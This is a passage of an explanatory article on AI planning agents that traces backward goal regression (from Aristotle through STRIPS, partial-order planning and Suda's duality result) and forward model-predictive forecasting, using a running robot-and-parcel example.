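# Agents that plan backward from goals and forecast the outcomes of their actions

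## Choosing actions by their consequences

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a robot, a chess program and a language model that operates a web browser. Some agents choose what to do by predicting where their actions would lead. Russell and Norvig (1995), in the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with an automated taxi at a road junction. The taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on. The correct choice depends on the passenger's destination, so even a perfect description of the junction is not enough to determine it. The taxi's program has to predict where each option would lead from its present position, then compare those results with the destination.

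Most of the theory of planning elaborates that arrangement. A smaller case than a taxi in traffic makes the parts easier to see.

### A robot, a key and a parcel

A robot stands in an office. A hall connects the office to a storeroom, and the storeroom holds a parcel. The robot's task is to get the parcel into the office. At the start, these facts hold:

- The robot is in the office, with nothing in its grip.
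- The key to the storeroom is in the office.
- The parcel is in the storeroom.
- The door between the hall and the storeroom is locked. (The way between the office and the hall is always open.)

The robot has four kinds of action, and it can carry the key and the parcel at the same time.

| Action | What must be true first | What becomes true | What stops being true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move to an adjoining room | The robot is next door; for the storeroom door, the door is unlocked | The robot is in the new room | The robot is in the old room |
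| Pick up an item | The robot and the item are in the same room | The robot holds the item | The item lies in that room |
| Unlock the storeroom door | The robot is in the hall and holds the key | The door is unlocked | The door is locked |
| Put down an item | The robot holds the item | The item lies in the robot's room | The robot holds the item |

The second column lists each action's *preconditions*, the things that must be true before the action can work. The last two columns list its *effects*. This is a common way to lay out a planning problem. In *CS 730/830*, a set of lecture slides for an introductory AI course, Ruml uses it for a shopper who must come home with a drill, milk and bananas. The shopper has only two kinds of action, going somewhere and buying something.

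A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, as far as the agent represents it. The four facts above make up the robot's starting state. They don't include the parcel's weight or whether a person is standing in the hall, so the robot can't take either into account when it plans. An agent's senses also miss much of what it needs to know. Russell and Norvig give the example of a driver who is not looking in the mirror and so can't see a car in the next lane. To judge whether changing lanes is safe, the driver has to remember the car and estimate where it is now.

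A *goal* is a condition that the agent tries to make true. Here the goal is that the parcel is in the office, and many states satisfy it. The key may end up in the hall or still in the robot's grip, and the robot may end up in any room. A goal only separates the states that satisfy it from those that don't, which is often too crude. Many routes get a taxi to its destination, but some are quicker or safer than others, so Russell and Norvig also describe agents with a *utility function*, which assigns each state a number for how desirable it is. The agent needs these numbers when outcomes are uncertain, because an agent that only ranks outcomes from best to worst can't determine whether a small chance of the best is better than a near-certainty of the second best.

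### What a world model does

The table of actions is a *world model*, which is anything that lets an agent predict the state that will follow an action. The model is a function *f* that takes the present state *s* and an action *a* and gives the next state, *f*(*s*, *a*). A neural network with millions of learned numbers can compute this function, or someone can write it out as rules. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that writes such rules for business software. It edits a record, watches for changes that it did not make, and writes rules that each pair a condition with a resulting change. If raising the quantity on an order line also raises the line's total, a rule probably links the two. To predict what an action will do, the agent applies every rule whose condition holds and collects the changes.

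Researchers use the term "world model" in other ways too. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its generated video looks, while a researcher who trains agents by reward asks whether it improves their performance. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports no consensus on what a world model is or should predict, and proposes its own definition: a compressed model of how the physical world changes from state to state, built with limited computing power. The broader, functional sense is the useful one for planning because it covers both the robot's table and a large neural network.

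*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a predicted future can look plausible without faithfully following the agent's actions or helping anyone decide. For example, a video generator might produce a convincing film of the robot entering the storeroom. If it produces the same film whether or not the robot has the key, it doesn't help in deciding whether to fetch the key.

Chu and colleagues distinguish a model that predicts a single transition from one that can chain transitions together without breaking the rules of its domain. This chaining is called *forward simulation*. The agent applies the model to the current state, then to the predicted state, and so on. One such run is a *rollout*, and the number of steps ahead that the agent considers is its *horizon*. *Against the Monolithic Wireless World Model* (2026), a paper on radio networks, uses *H* for the horizon. The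 model takes the current state and a candidate sequence of actions, and returns the predicted states for the next *H* steps.

The parcel errand shows why the horizon matters. The shortest successful plan has eight actions: picking up the key, moving to the hall, unlocking the door, entering the storeroom, picking up the parcel, returning to the hall, moving to the office and putting the parcel down. A robot with a horizon of five steps can foresee itself holding the parcel in the storeroom, but no sequence it examines ends with the parcel in the office. Unless its evaluation also counts holding the parcel as progress, the robot rates that outcome no higher than spending five steps wandering between the office and the hall.

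A *planner* is the process that uses a world model and a goal to select actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, whether or not it involves planning. World models and policies are easy to confuse when both are neural networks, but a world model predicts what would follow from an action, while a policy determines which action to take now. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* therefore classes systems that turn camera images and a spoken instruction directly into robot movements as primarily policies.

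### Forecasting and back-chaining

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, calls an agent's reasoning consequentialist when the agent takes an action because it forecasts that the action will lead to an outcome it prefers. In ethics, the word refers to a theory of what makes acts right, but here it describes only how an agent selects its actions, whether or not those actions are moral. The agent must forecast the outcome of each option, prefer some of those outcomes to others, and choose its action based on that preference.

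Forecasting is the most direct way to meet those requirements. The agent predicts what would follow from each candidate action and compares the results. The model predicts that the robot will face a locked door if it walks straight to the hall, but can open the door if it picks up the key first. A chess program that searches through its own moves and the opponent's replies also works forward from actions to outcomes, though in a very narrow world.

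*Back-chaining* starts from the goal and works backward to what must come first. For the robot to put the parcel down in the office, it must be carrying the parcel. To pick the parcel up, it must get into the storeroom, which requires an unlocked door, which requires the key. Each of these conditions is a *subgoal*, sought because it enables a later step toward the goal. Arbital rightly describes back-chaining as "one particular way" of solving the problems that a consequentialist agent faces. Like forecasting, back-chaining depends on predicted results. The robot can reason from "the door must be unlocked" to "use the key" only because its model links using the key to an unlocked door. The formal version, goal regression, computes exactly what must hold before an action for the goal to hold after it.

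These chains can be long. In Arbital's example, a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which brings prize money, which pays for a rental car to drive to the supermarket for milk. No chess program reasons past the end of the game. Arbital describes the ability to follow consequences from one domain into another as a critical part of human intelligence. The same ability lets a planner find ways to reach its goal that its designer never considered.

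### Aristotle on deliberation

Aristotle describes backward planning in *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observes that people take the end as given and deliberate about the means. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. If several means would work, the person looks for the easiest and best. If only one would, the person asks how to bring it about, then how to bring about whatever that requires, until they reach something they can do. They then carry out the steps in reverse order, starting with the last one they found. On the robot's errand, reasoning back from the parcel leads finally to the key, so the robot starts by picking up the key.

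In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle describes a physician who reasons backward from health. Health requires a uniform state of the body, which requires warmth, and the physician continues until he reaches something he can produce himself, such as warmth by rubbing the patient. Aristotle calls this reasoning "thinking" and the process that starts from its last step "making". His *De Motu Animalium* uses the example of a coat. If having a coat requires B, and B requires A, one starts by getting A.

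Aristotle also says that a person gives up the project if the search reaches an impossibility, such as a need for money that nobody can raise. He counts what the person's friends could do as possible, which in modern terms enlarges the set of available actions. He compares deliberation to the analysis of a figure in geometry. According to a translator's note, the geometer supposes that the required figure is already drawn and works out what it implies until he reaches something he knows how to draw.

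*The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock, 1998) traces the basic idea of backward planning to Aristotle. The resemblance is close but incomplete. The philosopher Agnes Callard agrees that Aristotle holds the end fixed during deliberation, but argues that his kind of deliberation also depends on the person's ethical character. On this reading, the geometrical comparison carries a further requirement. Just as a geometer has to construct a true square by the rules, not something that merely looks like one, a person has to reach health or wealth in a way that keeps it a real good for them. The robot's planner has no such requirement and accepts any sequence of actions that puts the parcel in the office.

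### Behaviour that only looks like forecasting

Much behaviour looks as if it were chosen by forecasting its results, when no forecast took place. Spiders weave webs that catch prey because natural selection, which has no model of flies or of anything else, kept the genes of spiders whose webs had worked. It is still a fair approximation to say that spiders weave webs to catch prey. Arbital calls systems that behave this way *pseudoconsequentialist*. Its other examples include a rat that repeats the turns that led to food last time, and a program trained by reward to play the video game Pong, which may simply repeat whatever won before, with no model of what happens when the paddle moves.

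An observer will struggle to tell the two kinds of system apart until the world changes. When humans began to use birth control, natural selection did not promptly adjust their desires, so people still have the desires that led to children in the ancestral environment. Russell and Norvig make the same point about driving. One taxi follows a fixed rule, "if the car in front brakes, brake". Another works out that the car in front will slow down and that braking is the way to avoid hitting it. When rain starts, the second taxi needs to learn only how well its brakes work on a wet road, and all the behaviour that depends on braking changes accordingly. For the first, a programmer has to rewrite many rules. However, the fixed rule takes almost no computation, and Russell and Norvig concede that the forecasting taxi appears less efficient.

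*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this sensitivity to change to define agents formally. An agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper also gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. Its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is aware of the move should go left.

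In harder cases, the answer depends on what one counts as the system. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep working as before. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues conclude that for most systems trained by reward, the training process counts as an agent, but the resulting policy, once frozen, generally does not.

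This definition is wider than Arbital's idea of consequentialist reasoning. The mouse could become aware of the change through repeated trials and pass the test without ever forecasting anything. A forecasting agent can change course before it has tried the new course even once. Selection can also produce agents that forecast, as natural selection eventually did with humans. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular trained network forecasts, because the way it was trained does not settle the question.

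If somebody moves the key from the office to the hall, a robot that replays the eight actions that worked yesterday will fail to pick it up. A robot with a planner, once it has the key's new position, will use the same table of actions to go to the hall and pick the key up there. But the table must also cover whatever has changed. If the storeroom door now locks itself whenever it closes, and the table has no entry for that, the planner will produce the old plan and predict that it will succeed.

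This raises two questions. The first is how a planner can use a world model to find a sequence of actions that reaches its goal, searching forward or backward, when there are far more possible sequences than it could examine. The second is what happens when the world model leaves something out.

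## Working backward from the goal

The robot in the parcel errand has 17 actions: four moves between adjoining rooms, six ways of picking something up (two items in three rooms), six ways of putting something down, and unlocking the storeroom door. These make about seven billion sequences of eight actions, nearly all of them impossible or pointless. Only one of the 17 actions can get the parcel into the office, which is putting it down there. A planner that starts from the goal can set the other 16 aside for now and work out what that action requires.

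### Means-ends analysis

One of the first planning programs, the General Problem Solver (GPS) of 1959, partly reasoned this way. According to Alcázar Saiz (2014), in *Generation and Exploitation of Intermediate Goals in Automated Planning*, its designers intended it to solve any problem that could be defined formally. Its central method was *means-ends analysis*, which the planning researcher Sacerdoti set out step by step in a 1981 survey. The program compares the present state with the goal and chooses the action that would most reduce the difference between them. If the action is possible at once, the program applies it to its model of the world and compares again. If not, the action's preconditions become a subgoal, which the program tries to achieve by the same procedure. When it can't achieve a subgoal, it goes back and tries another action.

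On the parcel errand, the difference is that the parcel is not in the office. The program works backward from putting the parcel down there until it reaches the step of entering the storeroom. That step has two preconditions that don't hold yet: the robot must be in the hall, and the door must be unlocked.

Suppose the program deals with the robot's position first. The robot can move to the hall immediately, so the program adds that move to the plan. When the program turns to the door, it needs the key, so it has to send the robot back to the office and out to the hall again. The resulting plan works but has ten steps instead of eight. Sacerdoti counts this problem with joint conditions among the most serious weaknesses of the basic methods. The program usually has no good basis for choosing which condition to work on first, so it often picks a bad order.

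Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS* (short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), adopted means-ends analysis for a robot at the institute that pushed boxes between rooms. The robot was called Shakey because its television camera shook so much when it moved (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993, *STRIPS, a retrospective*). Nilsson and Fikes rejected the simpler method of applying every possible action to the starting state, then every possible action to each result, and so on. They expected many actions to be possible at any moment, which would have made the tree of results too large.

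Fikes and Nilsson also had to decide how to describe what an action changes. An earlier planner for the same robot, written by Cordell Green, treated planning as a proof in formal logic. It needed a separate statement for everything an action didn't change, such as that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. After each move in a plan, it might have to prove again that a particular box was still in place. Researchers call this difficulty the *frame problem*. In STRIPS, each action has a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete, and the program leaves everything else unchanged. They later called this representation arguably the key technical contribution of the work. The robot's table of actions in the parcel errand has the same form.

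The convention is limiting because in STRIPS only one action can happen at a time, actions take effect instantly, and nothing changes except through the planned actions. Fikes and Nilsson concede that their treatment of the frame problem was "vague and flawed" until others made it precise years later, but most planning research used the framework anyway.

STRIPS looked for a difference between the current state and the goal by trying to prove that the goal was already true. If it could not complete the proof, it searched for actions that would add the missing facts. At this stage it ignored the facts that an action would delete, so the action it chose could remove another fact that the proof relied on.

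### The regression rule

Goal regression takes the deleted facts into account from the start. Let an action have a set of preconditions *pre*, a set of added facts *add* and a set of deleted facts *del*, and let the current subgoal be a set of facts *t*. Suda (2013), in *Duality in STRIPS planning*, gives the rule in its standard form. The planner can regress *t* through the action if the action deletes nothing in *t*:

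*del* ∩ *t* = ∅

The new subgoal, which must hold just before the action, is then

*t*′ = (*t* ∖ *add*) ∪ *pre*

To form the new subgoal *t*′, the planner removes the facts that the action makes true from the old subgoal *t* and adds the action's preconditions. In any state that satisfies *t*′, the action is possible and leads to a state that satisfies *t*. The planner repeats this step until it reaches a subgoal whose facts are all true in the starting state.

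The action must also be *relevant*, meaning it supplies at least one fact in the subgoal, so that *add* ∩ *t* is not empty. A planner without this condition would still produce only correct plans, so Suda treats relevance as a matter of efficiency. Regressing through an irrelevant action removes nothing from the subgoal and may add preconditions, which makes the new subgoal at least as hard to satisfy as the old one.

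The rule that an action can't undo part of the subgoal can determine the order of actions. In *Regression Planning*, a chapter of an online AI textbook, a robot must deliver coffee to Sam and end up holding coffee. Delivering can't be the last action because it leaves the robot without coffee, so the robot must deliver the coffee and then pick up another.

The table below applies the rule to the parcel errand. "Door open" means that the storeroom door is unlocked, so the robot can pass through. The planner starts from the goal "parcel in office" and fills in the rows from top to bottom, so the first row is the last step of the plan.

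| Step in the plan | Action | Fact it supplies | Subgoal before the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Put the parcel down in the office | Parcel in office | Robot in office, robot holds parcel |
| 7 | Go from the hall to the office | Robot in office | Robot in hall, robot holds parcel |
| 6 | Go from the storeroom to the hall | Robot in hall | Robot in storeroom, door open, robot holds parcel |
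| 5 | Pick up the parcel in the storeroom | Robot holds parcel | Robot in storeroom, door open, parcel in storeroom |
| 4 | Go from the hall to the storeroom | Robot in storeroom | Robot in hall, door open, parcel in storeroom |
| 3 | Unlock the storeroom door | Door open | Robot in hall, robot holds key, parcel in storeroom |
| 2 | Go from the office to the hall | Robot in hall | Robot in office, robot holds key, parcel in storeroom |
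| 1 | Pick up the key in the office | Robot holds key | Robot in office, key in office, parcel in storeroom |

Step 6 is an example of the rule. The subgoal is that the robot is in the hall and holds the parcel. Going from the storeroom to the hall deletes only "robot in storeroom", which is not part of the subgoal, so the planner may use this action. It replaces "robot in hall" with the action's two preconditions, "robot in storeroom" and "door open", and keeps "robot holds parcel".

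The robot passes through the storeroom door twice, and the door must be open both times. The planner adds "door open" to the subgoal at step 6, for the way out, and keeps it there until reaching the unlocking at step 3. The robot needs to unlock the door only once because no action in its table locks the door again.

The search ends at the bottom row because all the facts in it hold at the start. Reading the table from the bottom up gives the eight-step plan. The bottom row does not mention the door, so the same plan would succeed if the door were already unlocked, although step 3 would then be unnecessary.

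This is possible because a subgoal is a partial description that stands for every state in which its facts are true. The robot can be in any of three rooms, the key and the parcel can each be in one of those rooms or in the robot's grip, and the door is locked or unlocked. That makes 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 96 sensible states. The goal "parcel in office" covers 24 of them, and "robot in office, robot holds parcel" covers eight. With each regression, the planner works on a whole set of states at once.

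The table shows only the branch that succeeds. After step 8, four of the 17 actions are relevant, including picking the parcel up in the office. Regressing through that action gives "robot in office, parcel in office", which is the original goal plus one more condition. Searching further from there is pointless, because any plan that achieves both conditions achieves the goal along the way. *Regression Planning* points out that a planner can discard any subgoal that is a superset of an earlier one on the same path.

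### Several goals at once

The errand has a single goal, and its conditions fall into a natural order. Two goals, however, can interfere with each other even when each is easy alone. In the standard example, the *Sussman anomaly*, blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. The goals are to have A on B and B on C. The planner may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. It may put that block on the table or on another block that has nothing on top.

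Consider a planner that achieves one goal completely before it starts on the other:

- If it begins with A on B, it moves C to the table and A onto B. To get B onto C it must first take A off again, which undoes the first goal. It moves B onto C and then puts A back, for a total of five moves.
- If it begins with B on C, it makes that move at once, and now both B and C are on top of A. To free A it has to take B off C. Once it has put A on B, it must take A off again to restore B to C, and then put A back. This takes seven moves.

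The best plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first and last moves serve the goal of having A on B, and the second serves the goal of having B on C, so a planner that finishes one goal before starting the other can't find this plan. Tate (1975), who discusses the same three blocks, notes that STRIPS could reverse the order of its goals or try again to achieve one that it had undone. It could therefore solve some problems of this kind, but often with longer plans than necessary.

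Waldinger (1981), in *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously*, proposed making a plan for one goal and then modifying it to achieve a second goal too. He applied the strategy to a difficult blocks problem and to writing small programs, such as one that sorts three variables. Sacerdoti credits Waldinger and Warren with independently inventing goal regression, and describes how it works. The planner first tries to achieve the second goal at the end of the existing plan. If this fails, it regresses the second goal through the plan's last action and tries to achieve the result just before that action, without spoiling the first goal. If this fails too, it moves back one more action.

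With the three blocks, the plan for getting A onto B is to move C to the table and then A onto B. At the end of this plan, the planner can't put B on C without disturbing A, so it passes the goal "B on C" back through the last move. Moving A onto B doesn't affect whether B is on C, so the goal stays the same, and B must be on C before A moves. At that point, C is on the table and nothing is on top of B or C. The planner inserts the move of B onto C there, which gives the three-move plan.

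A planner can also regress both goals together from the beginning. If the last move puts A on B, the new subgoal is that B is on C, A is on the table, and both A and B are clear, meaning nothing is on top of them. Two more regressions lead to the starting position. If the last move puts B on C instead, the new subgoal requires A to be on B and B to be clear, which is impossible. The regression rule alone doesn't reject this subgoal, because the move deletes neither goal. The planner also needs a rule that a block with another block on it isn't clear.

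### Causal links and partial-order plans

Waldinger's method keeps the plan as a fixed sequence and looks for places to insert new steps. Planners can also leave the order open. *The Partial Order Causal Link Search Space* (2019), a university lecture, likens this approach to backward search because in both the planner adds actions that achieve a needed condition and tracks what it still has to achieve. But a partial-order planner fixes the order of two actions only when it has a reason to. If the storeroom held two parcels for the robot to fetch, the plan would have the robot enter before picking up either and leave after picking up both, but it would not specify which parcel to pick up first.

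Such a planner needs a record of why each action is in the plan, and it keeps one in the form of *causal links*. A causal link connects an action that supplies a fact with a later action that needs it. As *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* defines it, a partial plan consists of a set of actions, a set of causal links, a set of constraints on their order, and, if some actions still have unfilled variables, constraints on how to fill them. (POCL stands for partial-order causal link.)

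Another action *threatens* a link if it deletes the fact the link protects and could happen between the two linked actions. The planner removes the threat by requiring the other action to come before the action that supplies the fact or after the one that uses it. CogSci Summaries' notes on this approach describe causal links as the way to keep actions for different goals from interfering with each other.

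In the three-block problem, the links alone determine the order of the moves. C can move to the table only if nothing is on it, which is true at the start. Moving B onto C would make this false, so B has to move after C. Likewise, B can move only if nothing is on it, and moving A onto B would make that false, so A has to move after B. The planner arrives at the order C, B, A without trying the goals in the wrong order.

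The parcel plan has two links from unlocking the door, one to entering the storeroom and one to leaving it. An action that locked the door would threaten both. The planner finds no threat because its table contains no such action. Pollock argues that a planner cannot always determine whether one part of a plan interferes with another, so the check can fail even with a complete table.

Sacerdoti reports that leaving the order of actions open removes much of the backtracking typical of earlier planners. But it also makes it harder to work out what is true at a given point in the plan, because that depends on which of the unordered actions have already happened.

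### How hard the search can get

None of these methods makes planning easy in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time.

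The memory limit holds even though the shortest plan can be exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs, which is over a million for 20 discs. The algorithm in Bylander's argument doesn't store the plan. To find out whether one state can lead to another in at most *N* steps, it tries every possible state as a halfway point and checks each half in the same way, until it gets down to single actions. At any moment it remembers only one halfway point for each level of halving, and the number of levels grows with the logarithm of *N*. The parcel errand involves 13 facts, so it has at most 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of facts and needs about 13 levels. The algorithm is slow, however, because it works through an enormous number of halfway points.

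The problem stays PSPACE-complete even when the actions are simple, with at most two preconditions, all positive, and at most two effects. Every action in the parcel errand fits within this limit. Bylander found a few restrictions that guarantee a polynomial-time solution, but they are severe. Of the resulting classes, only the one whose actions have no preconditions seemed to him easy for means-ends analysis.

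The result applies to every kind of planner, forward or backward, but only in the worst case. For instance, a slightly modified blocks world belongs to one of Bylander's tractable classes, because a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom. But finding the shortest plan for blocks is NP-hard. Alcázar Saiz adds that the worst case is a poor guide to how planners perform on average.

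Another difficulty, peculiar to backward search, is that it can produce impossible subgoals, as it did with the three blocks. In the parcel errand, this happens at the second regression, where the subgoal is that the robot is in the office and holds the parcel. Picking the parcel up in the storeroom supplies "robot holds parcel" and deletes neither fact in the subgoal, so the rule allows it. The new subgoal is that the robot is in the office, the robot is in the storeroom, and the parcel is in the storeroom. Only 96 of the 8,192 combinations of facts are sensible, with everything in exactly one place, and none of those satisfies this subgoal. A planner that doesn't detect the problem can keep regressing from the subgoal but will never reach the starting state.

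Alcázar Saiz calls such subgoals *spurious*. Forward search doesn't produce them, because it only visits states that the agent can reach. One remedy is to replace separate facts with variables that can take only one value at a time, such as the robot's location. *Regression Planning* uses this representation, so its coffee robot can't be in the office and the coffee shop at once. Another remedy is to work out beforehand which pairs of facts can never be true together and drop any subgoal that contains such a pair.

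Checking pairs of facts for conflicts doesn't catch every impossible subgoal. Alcázar Saiz gives an example in which several robots have to paint the floor tiles of a room. Working backward, a planner can arrive at a subgoal in which every tile is painted, clear or occupied by the first robot. No two of these facts conflict, but the second robot has nowhere to stand. To detect this, the planner has to check every position the second robot might have and find that the known facts rule them all out.

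Recognising repeated work is harder too. A forward planner can look up a complete state in a table to check whether it has already visited that state. A backward planner should also discard a subgoal if it has already reached another, at no greater cost, that requires only some of the same conditions. An ordinary lookup table would miss this because it finds only exact matches.

HSPr, the backward version of the forward planner HSP, estimated the cost of reaching each fact from the starting state once and reused the estimates throughout the search, while HSP had to recompute them for every state. HSPr therefore examined states much faster, but the problems above outweighed this advantage, and Alcázar Saiz reports that it performed worse overall. Most researchers then abandoned backward search. Alcázar Saiz's own backward planner, FDr, included better checks for spurious subgoals and was consistently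 more efficient than its backward predecessors.

### Whether one direction is inherently easier

This history suggests that searching backward is simply the harder task. Suda proved that for STRIPS problems it isn't. His theorem pairs every problem with a *dual* problem, such that searching backward in the original amounts to searching forward in the dual. (He notes that the result already follows from a 1999 thesis by Massey.)

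Suppose that *X* is the set of all facts, *I* the facts true at the start, and *G* the goal. To construct the dual, one makes three changes:

- The new starting state is *X* ∖ *G*, which contains every fact except those in the old goal.
- The new goal is *X* ∖ *I*, which contains every fact that was false at the old start.
- Each action keeps its added facts, but its preconditions and its deleted facts change places.

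The dual of the parcel errand starts with 12 of the 13 facts, all except "parcel in office". Its goal consists of the nine facts that were false at the start of the original. In the original, putting the parcel down in the office requires "robot in office" and "robot holds parcel", adds "parcel in office", and deletes "robot holds parcel". In the dual, the same action requires "robot holds parcel", adds "parcel in office", and deletes "robot in office" and "robot holds parcel". Applying it to the dual's starting state leaves every fact except "robot in office" and "robot holds parcel". These two facts are the subgoal that regression produced at step 8.

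At every step, the facts that the backward search still requires in the original problem are the ones missing from the forward search's state in the dual. The backward search ends when all the facts it requires are true in the original's initial state. At that point, the dual state contains all the facts that were false in that initial state. So the dual has a solution if and only if the original does, and any forward planner can plan backward if it is given the dual.

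The states of the dual make no physical sense, since the robot starts in all three rooms at once. To test existing planners on such problems, Suda ran FF, LAMA and Mp on 1,564 problems from the International Planning Competitions and on their duals, with a limit of 180 seconds for each original or dual. FF and LAMA search forward through states using estimates of the remaining distance to the goal, while Mp translates each planning problem into a logic problem.

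| Planner | Originals solved | Duals solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FF | 1,009 | 136 |
| LAMA | 1,192 | 175 |
| Mp | 1,114 | 329 |

All three planners did far worse on the duals, partly because researchers had developed them for problems like the originals. Suda suspected two causes and tested them by changing FF. One was that forward planners don't normally check whether an action adds anything new to the current state, because in ordinary problems it nearly always does. In a dual problem this check serves as the relevance test, and adding it raised FF's total from 136 to 204.

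The other cause concerned *invariants*, facts that are true at the start and stay true after every action, such as the robot's being in only one room at a time. Planners rely on these facts. In the dual, the same information becomes properties that are true at the goal and stay true when one traces actions backward, and planners don't look for those. When Suda added a search for them, FF solved 682 duals. Turning off one of FF's search strategies, which failed on most duals, raised the total to 695.

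Two changes that had little or no effect on ordinary problems removed most of the gap, so the initial numbers greatly overstate how much harder the duals are. But 695 is still well below 1,009. Suda found that for most kinds of problem, FF's estimate of the remaining distance was much lower on the dual than on the original and so gave the search less guidance.

The dual was the better choice for a few kinds of problem. In Suda's tests, the modified FF solved 44 of 50 woodworking problems when run on the duals, while the ordinary FF solved 18 when run on the originals. The modified FF also solved more floor-painting problems (17 of 30, compared with 7) and more power supply restoration problems (45 of 50, compared with 39).

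Neither direction is therefore inherently easier across all STRIPS problems, because every problem that is easy in one direction has a dual that is easy in the other. Alcázar Saiz calls the two directions asymmetric because a forward search starts from one complete state and a backward search starts from a partial description. That is true of the problems people usually write, and Suda attributes the measured differences to such features of the test problems. The theorem depends on every subgoal being a list of facts that must be true, so it doesn't directly carry over to languages in which a goal or precondition can require a fact to be false.

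### Regression through a finished plan

Regression is also useful when the planner already has a plan, however it found it. The planner can then regress the goal through the plan's actions, without searching, to find which facts the remaining steps depend on at each point.

Fikes and Nilsson used this to supervise Shakey. The robot's actions often didn't go exactly as planned, but most of the differences didn't matter. So their program computed a *kernel* for each point in the plan, the set of facts that must hold there for the rest of the plan to succeed. After each action, the program checked the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal, and resumed the plan from the first one it found to be true. If none was true, it made a new plan.

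The right-hand column of the parcel table lists these kernels. If the key fails to turn at step 3, the kernel before step 4 is false because the door isn't open. The kernel before step 3 still holds, so the robot tries the lock again. If a colleague comes out of the storeroom and hands the robot the parcel in the hall, the kernel before step 7 is true, and the robot goes straight back to the office. The program assumed that the robot's sensor readings were correct. It also reused the old plan when it could, even where a new one might have been shorter, because Fikes and Nilsson assumed that replanning took a lot of computation.

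*Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the same computation to learn plans that cover families of problems. Its planner, MOOSE, uses an ordinary forward search to find the shortest plan for each separate goal in a few small training problems. It then regresses each goal through its plan and replaces the specific objects and places with variables.

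In one example, a robot has to bring a cake from the backyard to the kitchen, where there is also a dog. The plan is to go to the backyard, pick up the cake, go to the kitchen and put the cake down. Regressing the goal through the last action gives the subgoal "robot in kitchen, robot holds cake", which leaves out the dog because none of the actions depends on it. MOOSE generalizes this into the rule that a robot at a place, holding an object that belongs there, should put it down. One more regression yields the rule that a robot holding the object somewhere else should go to the right place and put it down. The four actions yield four rules. On a new problem, MOOSE repeatedly finds the rules that fit the current state and an unachieved goal, and applies the one with the fewest remaining steps.

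Because MOOSE handles goals one at a time, it is vulnerable to the problem that the Sussman anomaly illustrates. Chen and colleagues prove that, given suitable training problems, their method solves every problem in a family if the planner can achieve the goals in any order, using the shortest plan for each, and if these plans never exceed a fixed length. To see how often goals are independent in this way, they put the goals of competition problems in random order and planned for each goal in turn. Of the 1,184 resulting plans, 590 were valid. In 13 of the 38 kinds of problem, every plan was valid.

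Chen and colleagues tested MOOSE on eight kinds of classical problem, such as delivery by truck or ferry, and on four kinds that involve numbers. Of five separately trained versions, three solved every test problem and the other two each failed on one logistics problem. The other planners in the comparison, including LAMA, solved over 20% fewer. MOOSE's plans were better than LAMA's on five of the eight classical kinds and worse on the other three. They also used the learned rules to narrow the search of a planner that looks for shortest plans, and that planner solved an average of 182.8 of 240 problems. Narrowing the search this way doesn't guarantee the shortest plans, but the plans found in the tests were the shortest.

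These results come from problems that suit the method. Chen and colleagues chose eight kinds of problem in which finding a plan is easy but finding the best one is hard, and they removed route-finding from two of them. Each rule contains a fixed number of actions, but a route through a large building can have any number of turns. They leave such problems to future work. The number of training problems their proof requires can also grow exponentially with the size of the domain.

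## Forecasting the outcomes of possible actions

Goal regression assumes that every action does exactly what the table lists. If the storeroom lock sticks one time in ten, no set of preconditions guarantees that the door will open, so the robot has to compare its options by how likely each result is and how good it would be.

### The planning loop

An agent that plans this way repeats six steps:

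1. Estimate the present state from the observations so far.
2. Propose several sequences of actions.
3. Run each sequence through the world model to predict what would follow.
4. Score the predicted outcomes.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence.
6. Observe the result and return to step 1.

Engineers call this loop *model-predictive control*. The agent carries out only one action before it plans again, so that it can use each new observation to correct for prediction errors and outside disturbances (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Engineers traditionally built the model by hand (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019, *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*). The loop works the same way when a neural network has learned the model from data.

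Estimating the state takes some work, because sensors rarely show everything. The standard method, which Zhu sets out, is to keep a probability for each possible state. After an action, the agent uses the world model to work out how those probabilities have shifted, then corrects them with the new observation:

*p*(*s*ₜ | *h*ₜ) ∝ *p*(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ) × Σ *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁) *p*(*s*ₜ₋₁ | *h*ₜ₋₁)

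Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *o* the observation and *h* the whole history of observations and actions. The sum runs over all the states the world might have been in one step earlier.

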